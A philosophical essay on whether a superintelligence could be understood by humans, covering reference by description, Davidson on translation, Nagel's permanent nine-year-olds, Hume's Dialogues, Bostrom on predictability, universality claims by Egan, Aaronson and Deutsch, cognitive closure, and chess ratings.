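People can think about a particular thing they have never encountered and don't understand, as long as they have a description that fits only that thing. For example, suppose mathematicians have proved a theorem in a formal language, but nobody has found its shortest proof in that language. Every proof in the language is a finite string of symbols, so there must be a shortest length. If several proofs have that length, we can choose the one that comes first in alphabetical order. The description then fits exactly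 one string.

We know that this string is at most 10,000 symbols long, that each of its steps follows from earlier ones by the rules, and that a simple program could check it. In principle, we could find it by trying every string in order of length, but there are 50ⁿ strings of length *n*, or about 10¹⁷⁰ for only 100 symbols, which is too many to try in practice. We don't know what idea the proof uses, and even if we saw it, we might verify every line without understanding why it worked. A mathematician can still ask whether it is less than half as long as the known proof, and that question has a definite answer.

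Alston thought that names depend on descriptions too. Suppose someone says that Jane is spiteful, but suspects that the listener is only pretending to know who Jane is. The listener can show that he does know by saying that she is Fred's sister-in-law. A listener who knows only that somebody is called John Krasnick knows almost nothing about him, and would have little reason to care whether he is odd. Similarly, according to Alston, people care what God is like because they already identify him as the source of their being or the judge of their sins.

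Many philosophers now think that Alston asked for too much. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can use a name to refer to a person without knowing any description that fits only that person, because a chain of speakers connects that use to the people who first used the name. But nobody can start such a chain by meeting a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so people have to refer to it with a description, such as "the first superintelligence that anyone builds".

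A description may not fit anything that exists. In the 1840s, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. Astronomers who talked about Vulcan were wrong, but their claims made sense, because they knew what they were looking for and could discover that it wasn't there. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, today's forecasters will have made the same kind of mistake.

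The objector might accept all this but complain that such descriptions capture only the outside of a thing. René Descartes had an answer in a letter to Marin Mersenne of 27 May 1630. He claimed to know that God freely created the truths of mathematics, even though a finite mind cannot comprehend God. He wrote that we can touch a mountain with our hands but can't put our arms round it as we could round a tree. Similarly, he thought we can know a thing by touching it with our thought, without embracing it as comprehension requires.

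In Descartes's comparison, a man touching a mountain can tell that it is hard, cold, steep at that spot, and far bigger than he is. But he learns nothing about the other side, and he might mistake one cliff for the whole mountain. The comparison shows that we can know something about a thing without comprehending it, but it doesn't show how much we could know about a superintelligence, or whether that would include what we needed to know.

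Descartes's God is also much harder to reason about than any machine. *Beyond Us* concludes that if God could have created a different logic, we could trust none of our arguments about what is impossible for him. Nobody supposes that a superintelligence could make two and two equal five, so we can still use arithmetic and logic to reason about one, however much better it is at using them.

### Translating from Plutonian

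Davidson first gave his argument in a December 1973 address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued against the idea that different peoples or periods have "conceptual schemes" so different that nobody could translate between them. He noticed that people who argue for this idea tend to undermine it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that the Hopi language contained a view of the world too alien to line up with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

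Davidson says translation between two languages fails totally if no significant range of sentences in one can be translated into the other, and partially if only some can. He considered a short argument that total failure is impossible, because any evidence that we couldn't interpret an activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He believed the conclusion but thought he had to argue for it, not just assert it. He began with the connection between speech and belief. A man who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing it, and it is hard to see how we could attribute such a complicated intention to him without being able to translate his words.

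The later part of Davidson's argument depends on truth. Speakers of a wholly alien language would have to say mostly true things that we couldn't translate, but Davidson denied that we understand truth in a language apart from translating it into our own. An interpreter also has to start by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, because otherwise their utterances would give no clue to their meaning. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. According to the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, nobody could be in a position to judge that other people had concepts or beliefs radically different from one's own. Crumley (1989), in *Talking lions and lion talk*, defends Davidson but thinks that the argument rests on another principle besides charity.

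By this argument, if we could interpret nothing a machine did, we would have no more reason to call it a mind than to call the weather one. Vinge came close to this view when he acknowledged that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature.

Someone might hope to show in steps that an uninterpretable mind is possible, as the species-gap argument does. Davidson considered a series in which we can translate the language of Saturn into English and Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

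This answer is not decisive. Suppose the Saturnian listens to Plutonian broadcasts and then tells us where the next Plutonian ship will land, and is right fifty times in a row. We would have good evidence that it understood the broadcasts, even though we couldn't translate a word of them. Davidson could reply that we would by then have interpreted the Plutonians a little, as beings who plan landings and tell one another about them. That seems right, but it doesn't help the objector. If we have grounds for calling something a mind only when we can interpret some of what it does, then we already understand something about every mind we have grounds to discuss.

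### Permanent nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson's view limited the world to what humans could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) against the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the claim more formally: necessarily, if a thing exists, it is possible that someone who counts as one of us conceives that it exists. To count as one of us, a person must have mental abilities neither far above nor far below Nagel's own. The claim allows for learning, as when a person who has never seen snow acquires the idea of it, but someone who had to gain a much better mind to conceive of a thing would no longer count as one of us.

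Nagel asks the reader to consider people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They can think and talk about much of the world, but they will never grasp some truths because they cannot acquire the necessary concepts. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and might understand things that we never could. Nagel needs to show only that this idea makes sense, not that any truths really are closed to humans.

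The example is more persuasive if one of these people is a philosopher who suspects that there are truths none of them could ever understand. A friend tells him that this makes no sense, since he can't give an example. The friend is wrong, as any physicist could confirm. Now suppose that there are no physicists, because these people are the most intelligent beings in the universe. The laws of physics would be the same, so the philosopher's suspicion would still be correct, though nobody could confirm it.

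A follower of Davidson can reply that Nagel's example involves only a partial failure of translation. We can translate everything the nine-year-olds say, and we agree with them about tables, rain and who is taller than whom. They could recognise us as speakers because they understood much of what we said. Davidson argued mainly against the possibility of total failure, and he said he would neglect cases where translation works in only one direction. Nagel's example therefore doesn't show that we could make sense of a mind whose every thought was closed to us.

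Edward also complains that Nagel never says why his opponents hold their view. According to Nagel, they believe that if we can correctly apply even one general concept, such as existence, to a thing, then concepts within our reach must be enough to describe everything about it. The example of the nine-year-olds shows why most people find this incredible, but nobody would believe something so odd without a reason. Edward compares Nagel's approach to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

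He thinks there is a better argument, which grants the opponents their point about concepts. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players show the child on the board how the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Tests reveal that this child will only ever follow simple cases, yet the explanation uses no concept that the child lacks. Similarly, a superior being might give a true description using only our concepts, and we might still be unable to understand it.

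This also helps defend Davidson against Nagel, who called him an idealist, someone who thinks that reality cannot extend past what we can conceive. Nagel's reason was that Davidson denied that another language could state a truth that ours could not. But Davidson could deny that and still accept that some truths are beyond our understanding, because, as the chess example shows, being able to state a truth in our language doesn't guarantee that we can understand it.

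Edward's example is probably a better model of much of what a superintelligence would do. Its plan for a factory might run to a billion lines, all about pipes, valves and temperatures, and perhaps no engineer would ever understand how the whole thing worked. We could still discuss the plan in ordinary words. Nagel's example fits the harder case, in which the plan depends on a concept that no human can acquire, but even then we could describe some of the plan's parts and many of its effects. Davidson's argument rules out neither case.

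### Cleanthes and the mystics

In Part IV of David Hume's eighteenth-century *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, two characters have a very similar quarrel about God. Demea insists that God's nature is incomprehensible and in no way like ours. Cleanthes, who thinks God has a mind somewhat like a human one, asks how mystics who call God absolutely incomprehensible differ from sceptics or atheists, who say that the first cause of everything is unknown and unintelligible. He argues that both admit to knowing nothing about it, and that the mystics only add some praise and a name "without any meaning".

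Cleanthes too accepts that God is partly incomprehensible, but not wholly. He readily allows that God has many powers and attributes we cannot comprehend, and asks only that the ideas we do have be correct as far as they go.

Demea accuses Cleanthes of calling people names instead of reasoning with them. He then describes a God who is perfectly simple and never changes, whose love and hatred are a single act, and who never has a new thought. Cleanthes answers that a being without distinct and successive thoughts has no reason, will or love, and so "is no mind at all". He says that people who believe in such a being are atheists without knowing it. Demea meant to describe a mind far above ours, but his description leaves out everything that gave him a reason to call it a mind. Davidson's followers would say the same of a machine that nobody could interpret.

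Cleanthes's idea of a mind may be too narrow. He says that he knows of no mind except one resembling the human, and he treats thinking one thing after another as essential to having a mind. A machine that worked on a million problems at once would not fit this idea well, yet it might prove theorems, answer questions and change its plans when circumstances changed. Those abilities would be good reasons to call it a mind. But we could describe and partly understand them, so the example doesn't support Demea's position either.

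The third speaker, Philo, points out that by Cleanthes's standard almost all orthodox theologians are atheists. He also objects to using a superior mind as an explanation. Followers of Aristotle said that bread nourishes by its nutritive faculty, which was a disguised way of admitting they didn't know how. Philo thinks it is no better to say that God's ideas are in order because that is the nature of a rational God.

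People discussing superintelligence can easily offer a forecast in place of an explanation. Saying that a machine "would be intelligent enough to find a way" to cure a disease or escape from a locked laboratory doesn't explain how it would do so. It may still be a reasonable forecast if the speaker has grounds for thinking that a way exists and that such a machine would find it. Similarly, a patient can reasonably expect a good surgeon to deal with a complication that the patient couldn't name. The patient can base that expectation on surgeons' records, and the speaker needs comparable evidence.

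### What the objection still rules out

Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be totally incomprehensible cannot consistently make confident predictions about it, such as that it will cure cancer or that it will kill us. They cannot even call either outcome probable, because they claim to know nothing that would support such a judgment.

Someone who says that superhuman minds are only partly incomprehensible may describe them in detail, but has to explain why those details are knowable. Vinge suggested that in a world with such minds, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. In his 1998 replies, he accepted Nielsen's examples of goals that would stay out of reach, but still thought that extreme successes were possible. People could state and measure such results without ever understanding how anyone achieved them, but the suggestion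 conflicts with Vinge's strongest phrase, "completely unknowable".

Vinge seems to have felt the difficulty of discussing something beyond comprehension. In the message of 16 September that Hanson forwarded to the email list, he said that before speculating he usually admitted that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". He then ranked several possibilities by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put first a very fast transition driven by large numbers of small connected systems, and second the possibility that superhuman minds would never appear because engineers would never learn to manage such complicated software. These were mostly forecasts about how the change might happen, and his doubts about understanding superhumans applied least to that question.

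### Steering and imagining

In the 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom separated three claims: that superintelligence would arrive, that progress would then become extremely fast, and that the world afterward would be unpredictable. A person could accept either of the first two and reject the third. He also stressed that the third claim is a strong one, since its defenders say that nobody could know what that world would be like, not merely that we know little about it.

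If they were right, Bostrom argued, we would have no reason to try to bring superintelligence about in a good way rather than a bad one, because we couldn't anticipate what our present actions would lead to. The point is easy to see in the usual formula for the expected value of an action *a*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if we choose action *a*, V(*o*) is how good that outcome would be, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If we know nothing about how our choices affect what happens after superintelligence arrives, we have to use the same probabilities for every action. Every action then has the same expected value, counting only what happens after that point. We would have no grounds to prefer careful design to careless design, or one builder to another.

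This argument doesn't prove that the world after superintelligence is predictable, because the claim that it is unpredictable could be discouraging and still be true. The argument also doesn't cover every choice. Someone who is fairly content with the present world and dislikes gambling at unknown odds could have a reason to delay superintelligence without being able to predict anything about it. The argument works best against people who say that everything after superintelligence is unpredictable but also recommend a particular way of building the first one, since they must give up one of those positions.

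Bostrom also distinguished predicting what a mind will do from imagining what it is like to be that mind. Suppose we knew that the minds in control of the future wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible. We might have no idea how their most intense pleasures would feel, and in this sense they could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But we might still predict a good deal about their behaviour, and even about how they thought.

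People can predict behaviour that depends on experiences they cannot have. A man who has been colour-blind from birth, for example, can predict that drivers will stop at a red light. Nagel made a related point in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" As a reviewer of one of his books puts it in The New York Review of Books, we could know everything about how a bat's brain handles sonar without having the slightest idea what the bat's experience is like. Nagel was drawing attention to what we would be missing, but what we would know matters more to a forecaster, since someone who knew all that about the brain could predict very well which way the bat would turn.

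When we can't imagine another mind, we do lose one way of predicting it. We often predict other people by asking what we would do in their place, and this works because they are built much as we are. The method is least reliable for minds unlike ours, and we may not notice when it fails, because an imagined motive feels just as convincing whether or not the other mind has it. The colour-blind man doesn't have this problem, because he relies on what he has seen drivers do.

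Bostrom admitted that a forecaster could also fail for reasons other than a lack of imagination. Even if we knew exactly what a superintelligence wanted, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best achieve it. For example, we could be sure that it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible and still have no idea what it would build.

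## Whether the gap above humans could be like the gap below them

We can learn about our own position from Vinge's goldfish and Nagel's nine-year-olds only if some mind could stand above ours as ours stands above a simpler one. The species-gap argument relies on the same assumption. Some people reject this assumption because they think humans have already crossed the only threshold in comprehension. On this view, a superintelligence would think faster and know more than we do, but a person could eventually follow any of its thoughts. Others think human minds have fixed limits, as every other animal's do, and that we are badly placed to notice them.

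### Steps from zero to one

Robin Hanson argued for a single threshold in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay. He thought that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish can't think abstractly, so they understand nothing about us. Humans can, and have also built up computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, which together cover quite a variety of minds.

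Hanson treated abstraction as a threshold because theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. A monkey with one alarm call for leopards and another for eagles has a useful system, but it can't use those calls to say that there was no leopard yesterday. Hanson allowed that people might need new concepts to understand future minds, but he saw little reason to think they couldn't develop those concepts or have someone explain them. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He also thought the limits of one person don't limit humanity, since groups already understand things that none of their members does.

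However, people can understand the general nature of a mind without comprehending the mind itself. A medical student may know in general how the immune system works and still be unable to follow why one patient's has attacked her joints. A company's engineers may together understand an airliner, but each understands only a part and trusts colleagues about the rest. Hanson gives good reasons to expect that people could learn what sort of mind a superintelligence was, but weaker reasons to expect that anyone could follow its reasoning on a hard problem.

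Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) quotes Hanson with approval and adds an account of what separates humans from chimpanzees. Humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate unusually well within their groups. He thinks these traits led to two steps from zero to one that nobody can repeat.

Symbolic language made science possible. People went from having no physics to having a physics that predicts the movements of the planets so accurately that the predictions can now be improved only a little. Humans also developed technology that accumulates. Many animals use tools, but only humans keep improving the tools of their ancestors and store knowledge outside their heads. A superintelligence could harvest more energy and build bigger libraries, but it would be extending what humans already do.

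Vinding stresses that most of this happened long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we have, but no culture that could teach it. He quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks we can understand what might happen ten million years from now better than people without symbolic reasoning could understand what would happen a few tens of thousands of years after them.

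His argument shows that these two steps can't happen again, but there may be others. Gaining any ability that humans entirely lack would be another such step. Before language existed, nobody could have listed it as missing, so our failure to name another step is only weak evidence that there isn't one. It is still some evidence, because we can at least look for gaps in what we can think about, and centuries of science have not clearly found one.

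### Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch

People who believe that humans have passed the last threshold usually hold some form of the universality claim, that humans, given enough time and external aids, can understand anything that any mind can. The novelist Greg Egan, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist David Deutsch have each defended a version of it.

Egan explained his view with old computers in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), with the philosopher Russell Blackford. He said his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he was patient enough to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something similar applies to minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and have more facts to hand, but they would use the same general-purpose tools as we do, and with patience and "a very large notebook" we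 could understand whatever they told us. In another passage, published in Blackford's *Aurealis interview 2009* (2010), Egan said that scientists working with "advanced" concepts are mostly doing fairly simple things with ideas that other people haven't encountered.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson objected to the notion that future machines would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. He drew an analogy with computers. A finite automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory, can't check whether a long enough formula has matching brackets. A Turing machine, which can write on as much tape as it needs, can check any formula. It would be a mistake to expect another kind of machine to surpass Turing machines by as much again, because computer scientists think that above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some do it much more slowly. If greater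 minds are only faster, Aaronson concluded, we could still understand their history by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

Deutsch makes the boldest claim, in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He is replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees meant that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch says, we can use computers to make up the difference, as people have long used pencil and paper. If Rees meant that we lack some other capacity, which no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

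Deutsch's second answer skips a step. Everything could have an explanation even if some explanations are beyond human minds, just as the explanation of an eclipse is beyond a dog. To rule this out, Deutsch needs the further claim that humans are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that anyone could.

This differs from saying that the brain is a universal computer, as alanf, a commenter who defends Deutsch on LessWrong, insists. A laptop is about as universal as any physical computer can be, yet most of the programs people run on it understand nothing. So humans' ability to explain things must come from the program their brains run, and nobody knows how to write that program.

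In *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch says he has proved that "the Turing conjecture is true in physics" if quantum theory is true. Roughly, this means that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But he thinks nobody can prove anything about a general artificial intelligence until there is a theory of what one is. The same must be true of humans, so their universality remains a conjecture. Aaronson's claim about computing power has far better support, but it applies to understanding only if simulating a mind is enough to understand it.

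### A person with a pencil

The computational argument that stands behind all three versions goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a human clerk does when calculating by fixed rules:

1. Every computation consists of simple steps, such as reading a symbol, writing another in its place and moving to the next square. A finite table of rules determines each step.
2. One particular table describes a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if it has a description of that machine on its tape.
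3. A person with a pencil can follow that table, using paper as the tape.
4. So a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
5. A superintelligence's thinking is a computation, or a computation could reproduce it.
6. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out all the thinking of a superintelligence, step by step.

The fifth step holds by construction for a mind that runs on digital hardware, as long as the person also has a record of all the machine's input. For any other physical mind, it depends on physics being computable, which Deutsch's result supports. The argument also depends heavily on the person having paper to write on, because a brain alone has limited memory and is no more universal than any other finite device.

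How long a person would need to follow a mind's thinking depends on how much faster that mind is and on how finely its thinking has to be divided. Suppose that a superintelligence has thoughts just like ours but a million times faster, and that a person reads a transcript of them at the speed of ordinary thought. One hour of the machine's thinking would take the person a million hours to read. That is about 114 years without sleep (1,000,000 ÷ 8,766 hours per year), or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The machine would keep thinking during those 114 years, adding another million hours of thought, each of which would take a further 114 years to follow.

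At the speed Aaronson had in mind, ten thousand times ours, one hour of the machine's thought would take a person a little over a year to work through, so a team of historians might keep up with selected episodes. But a mind whose thoughts are unlike ours would leave no readable transcript, so somebody would have to simulate it by hand. If it performed 10¹⁵ elementary operations a second and a clerk with a pencil performed one, the clerk would need about 32 million years to simulate a single second of the machine's time. An hour would take 114 billion years, roughly eight times the age of the universe.

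These figures apply to someone who follows every step of the reasoning, which people rarely need to do. A mathematician may work on a problem for seven years, with many failed attempts, and publish a proof that a colleague can read in a month. If a superintelligence's results came with similarly short explanations, people could skip most of its thinking. So universality is useful in practice only if such explanations exist and people can understand them.

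### Whether the clerk understands

A person can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding it. Many children learn long division by moving digits around and have no idea why the method works. The philosopher John Searle built his "Chinese room" argument of 1980 on this point. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook, answering written questions in Chinese by matching symbols to symbols. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

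If that is right, a clerk who simulates a superintelligence may be no nearer to understanding it after 114 billion years. One common reply to Searle is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses this reply against Deutsch, arguing that when someone uses a pencil to work out what the brain cannot, the understanding must belong to the brain and the pencil together. On this account, the system understands the superintelligence but the person only carries out the steps, so the simulation doesn't show that a person could understand it.

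If carrying out the steps of a computation were enough for understanding, the computational argument would also apply to chimpanzees. The rule table of a universal Turing machine can be very short, and with enough training and rewards, perhaps a chimpanzee could learn to follow one by replacing one coloured tile with another. If it lived forever and had enough tiles, it could run a program that solves calculus problems, but nobody would say it understood calculus. wsinda, a commenter under *Interview with Greg Egan*, makes a similar point about earthworms, which have neurons as we do but show no sign of being able to understand us.

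Egan could reply that people do much more with a notebook than a chimpanzee moving tiles does. They name things they have worked out and then reason with the names. Someone who has the concept of a prime number can use it in one line of a proof without repeating the divisions it stands for. Mathematicians build concepts on other concepts in this way, so they can hold in a single thought ideas that would once have filled a book. This is a good reason to think that human understanding can go far beyond what an unaided brain could manage.

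It may not work for everything, because some things have no shorter description. This can be proved for strings of binary digits. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions more than ten digits shorter than *n*, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a description. A plan made by an intelligent machine would have far more order than a random string, but even its shortest explanation might have a million parts that all depend on one another.

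A superintelligence could not shorten that explanation either, but it might be able to keep all million parts in mind at once. Harald Striepe, another commenter under *Interview with Greg Egan*, argued that conscious understanding requires this, and therefore enough working memory. A person with a notebook could check each part against its neighbours and still never see why the whole plan worked. We would then fail to understand the machine's plan in the ordinary sense, even though the machine's only advantage over us would be more memory.

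Defenders of universality might say that the person would eventually succeed, by finding better concepts or by adding memory to the brain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that people could fill gaps in hardware by adding hardware. But allowing added hardware changes the claim. "Humans can understand anything" sounds much less surprising if it includes humans with vastly larger brains, and it offers little reassurance to a forecaster with an ordinary brain.

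### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposite view a name in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. He thought that different minds are closed to different things, so a monkey may be able to grasp something a rat can't, and that things we can't grasp are no less real.

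McGinn's main example was the link between brain and consciousness. He argued that a natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we can't form a concept of that property. We learn about experiences by looking inward and about brain tissue by examining it. Neither shows us the property that connects them, and he thought we couldn't reach it by reasoning from either kind of evidence. If he was right, more time and more paper wouldn't help. But people's failure to solve a problem so far doesn't show that they never will, and the example convinces mainly those who already think this problem is different from all the others.

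Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its organisation limits which beliefs it can come to have. He expected human minds to be bounded, because any mind has a particular structure that makes some thoughts accessible and others not. His point is more general than McGinn's, since it doesn't depend on an example of something we can't understand.

These positions could be about limits on what we can represent or on what we can understand. Thomas Hofweber notes in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* that it isn't clear which McGinn meant. People can represent many things they don't understand. For example, most people can have the thought that quantum theory is true without understanding the theory. Being unable to represent something at all would be more serious, because we couldn't even wonder whether it was true.

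### The honeybee and the Greek economy

Hofweber asks whether there are facts that humans can't represent in thought or language at all, even with unlimited time and memory. He excludes facts that are merely too long to state, such as the exact distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. About 10²⁴ grains make some 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, too many for anyone to list in practice, but a person could state any single distance and, with enough time, all of them. A fact is truly ineffable only if a friendly alien who knew it and had mastered our language still couldn't tell us what it was.

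His argument from simpler creatures starts with the honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can easily imagine aliens or gods whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed the bee's, and who could give examples of facts that we can't represent. As with Nagel's nine-year-olds, the argument doesn't depend on whether such beings exist.

Hofweber gives other arguments for this. Human minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects that people had to eat or avoid, and there is no obvious reason why such minds should be able to represent everything. If what is true and what we can represent coincided exactly, that would need an explanation. There are also more facts than sentences, because each real number has its own facts and there are more real numbers than sentences in any language. He finds this last argument weaker, because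 an alien could solve the problem by giving us names for the missing numbers.

The limit that worries him most is structural. The simplest sentences say that an object has a property, but "the bridge fell because the bolts had rusted" joins two whole statements with "because". A creature that could think only the simplest sentences might be able to refer to every object in the world, but it would still miss every explanation. Perhaps human thought lacks other structures like "because". If so, an alien couldn't help us by pointing or by teaching us names.

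Hofweber asks why, if so much is beyond us, we never seem to run into it. He imagines beings who know only the whole numbers, positive and negative, and can only add, subtract and multiply. These operations always give another whole number. The beings could answer every question they could ask, and they would naturally conclude that no other numbers existed. They would miss the infinitely many fractions between 1 and 2, because reaching those requires division. Human thought might be closed in the same way. Whenever we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, so tracing causes never leads us to something we can't represent.

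This would explain why centuries of science haven't found an obvious gap, which further weakens Vinding's evidence. But there is some reason to doubt that the closure would hold if a superintelligence existed. If a company buys a forest and sends in machines, the chimpanzees living there can represent the machines but not the sale that sent them. Their thought isn't closed under causes, and it became less so when humans moved in. Hofweber would expect our thought to be in good order with respect to whatever has affected us so far, but that doesn't include a superintelligence.

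Hofweber makes this case but rejects its conclusion. He argues that it depends on a mistaken view of what we do when we talk about facts. Consider the sentence "Anna said that it was raining". On the usual view, the words "that it was raining" refer to a proposition, and humans may be able to represent only some of the propositions that exist. On the view he prefers, those words specify what Anna said but don't refer to anything. "Anna said something" then works as a very long list of alternatives: Anna said that it was raining, or that snow is white, or that Rome is in Italy, and so on through everything our language can express.

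"We can represent every fact" works in the same way. It means that we can represent that snow is white, that Rome is in Italy, and so on, and each item on the list is true. Hofweber concludes that no aliens could represent more facts than we can, even if they had much better spaceships. He considers the objection that this is a trick, like a man claiming to own everything and then explaining that by "everything" he means his own things. Hofweber replies that the man has restricted the word, whereas on Hofweber's view "everything" is unrestricted and never referred to a realm of propositions. He says the choice between the two views is largely an empirical question about how people use language, and he sides with the one on which nothing is ineffable.

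This argument seems unsatisfying, because Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could make it in their own language and conclude that they could represent every fact, while any physicist could see what they were missing. Hofweber's conclusion also leaves most of the practical problem unsolved, because he distinguishes what we can represent from what we can comprehend. Edward's child at the chessboard, for example, could represent every move and still not follow the explanation.

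### Where universality would begin

People differ greatly in what they manage to learn, which is a problem for the view that humans are universal. If there is a threshold above which a mind can understand anything, it must lie at some level of ability. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch with an adult literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fell into the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory fails if they can't.

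Deutsch answered that some people with severe brain damage can't do things that apes can, and would need better hardware as well as better software. He didn't think this could be true of nearly a quarter of the population. His followers go further. According to *Universality and IQ*, Deutsch's interpreter Brett Hall holds that universality makes all people equally intelligent, in the sense that they have an equal capacity to learn.

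This position is consistent, and computing provides a precedent for it. A machine with slightly too few kinds of instruction can't compute everything, and adding one more kind may make it universal, with no stage in between. But human learning has no visible threshold like this between people who are limited and people who could learn anything. Teachers find that some pupils grasp algebra in a week, others take a year, and some never do. Many of those who never do can follow written instructions reliably, so they would meet the computational threshold. This suggests that following rules and understanding have different requirements.

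Deutsch could say that the pupils who failed lacked interest or good teaching, or that they would have succeeded given four hundred years. Perhaps they would have, but nobody can run that experiment, and a defender who can always ask for more time makes the claim nearly impossible to test. Even if D, a commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan*, could eventually understand everything the physicist Edward Witten thinks, that wouldn't help him in practice, because he doesn't have enough time.

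The alternatives to equal capacity are also awkward for the universality claim. If the threshold lies inside the human range, some people can understand everything and others with healthy brains can't, and it would be rather a coincidence for evolution to have stopped there. If there is no sharp threshold and universality comes in degrees, a mind more universal than any human's may be possible.

### The distance to perfect chess

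Vinding uses chess to argue that there is less room above us than people suppose. He was replying to a picture of intelligence as a scale on which a chimpanzee might score 60, a village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, with machines some day scoring many hundreds more. Players' strengths in chess are easier to measure, because Elo ratings predict how games between them will turn out. He gives these figures:

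| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest human rating | 2882 |
| Best possible player (estimate) | about 3600 |

In chess, the human range from beginner to Magnus Carlsen covers about 2,600 Elo points, and perfect play is only about 700 points above Carlsen. Computers took more than forty years to get from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by the end they had roughly a million times more computing power. If human ability occupied a tiny part of the scale, computers should have crossed it much faster.

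The history is good evidence against a very narrow human range in chess. The ratings are harder to interpret, partly because nobody has solved the game and the figure of 3600 is an estimate. Ratings also measure results against other players, and chess has a best possible result. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes, however much better it understands the position. Ratings therefore bunch together at the top of the scale for reasons unrelated to the limits of intelligence. A gap of 700 points is still large in practice, since Vinding calculates that the weaker side would score about 1.5 per cent.

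Chess is also a closed game, with sixty-four squares, no hidden information and rules that never change. A player can't win by inventing a new piece, while a scientist or a general may succeed by doing something nobody knew was possible. A different closed task can even reverse the result. The fastest human at multiplying ten-digit numbers is perhaps a few hundred times faster than a slow one, but a cheap laptop is many millions of times faster than either. Vinding grants that chess is far from the full picture, and it would be unwise to draw any conclusion from it about how far human understanding is from what is possible.

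Chess also poses some difficulty for the universality claim. D noted that the chess program Rybka is about 400 points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. So two systems can be equal as universal computers and still differ greatly in ability because one has a better program.

### Fire and embers

Even if people can't follow everything a particular mind thinks, they may be able to understand intelligence in general. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that they can, partly because claims of ineffability have a very poor record in science. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" in living things beyond physics and chemistry, but biologists have not needed one to explain how living things work.

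Yudkowsky and Soares's most interesting reason is that intelligence shows regularities. More or less the same genes produced human brains that made handaxes and human brains that designed nuclear reactors, so something about those brains must work across very different problems. They think people can study whatever recurs so reliably. If human brains were specialised like bee brains, which are good at building hives but can't build dams, we would need one region to make handaxes and another to build reactors, and there might be no general principles to discover.

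They also point to what people already know. Probability theory and computer science precisely define what it means for evidence to favour a hypothesis, and for one hypothesis to be simpler than another. Engineers understood all the principles behind Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, because they had written its code. There must be more to find in human psychology, since a mother can predict her child's behaviour better than any formal model of the brain.

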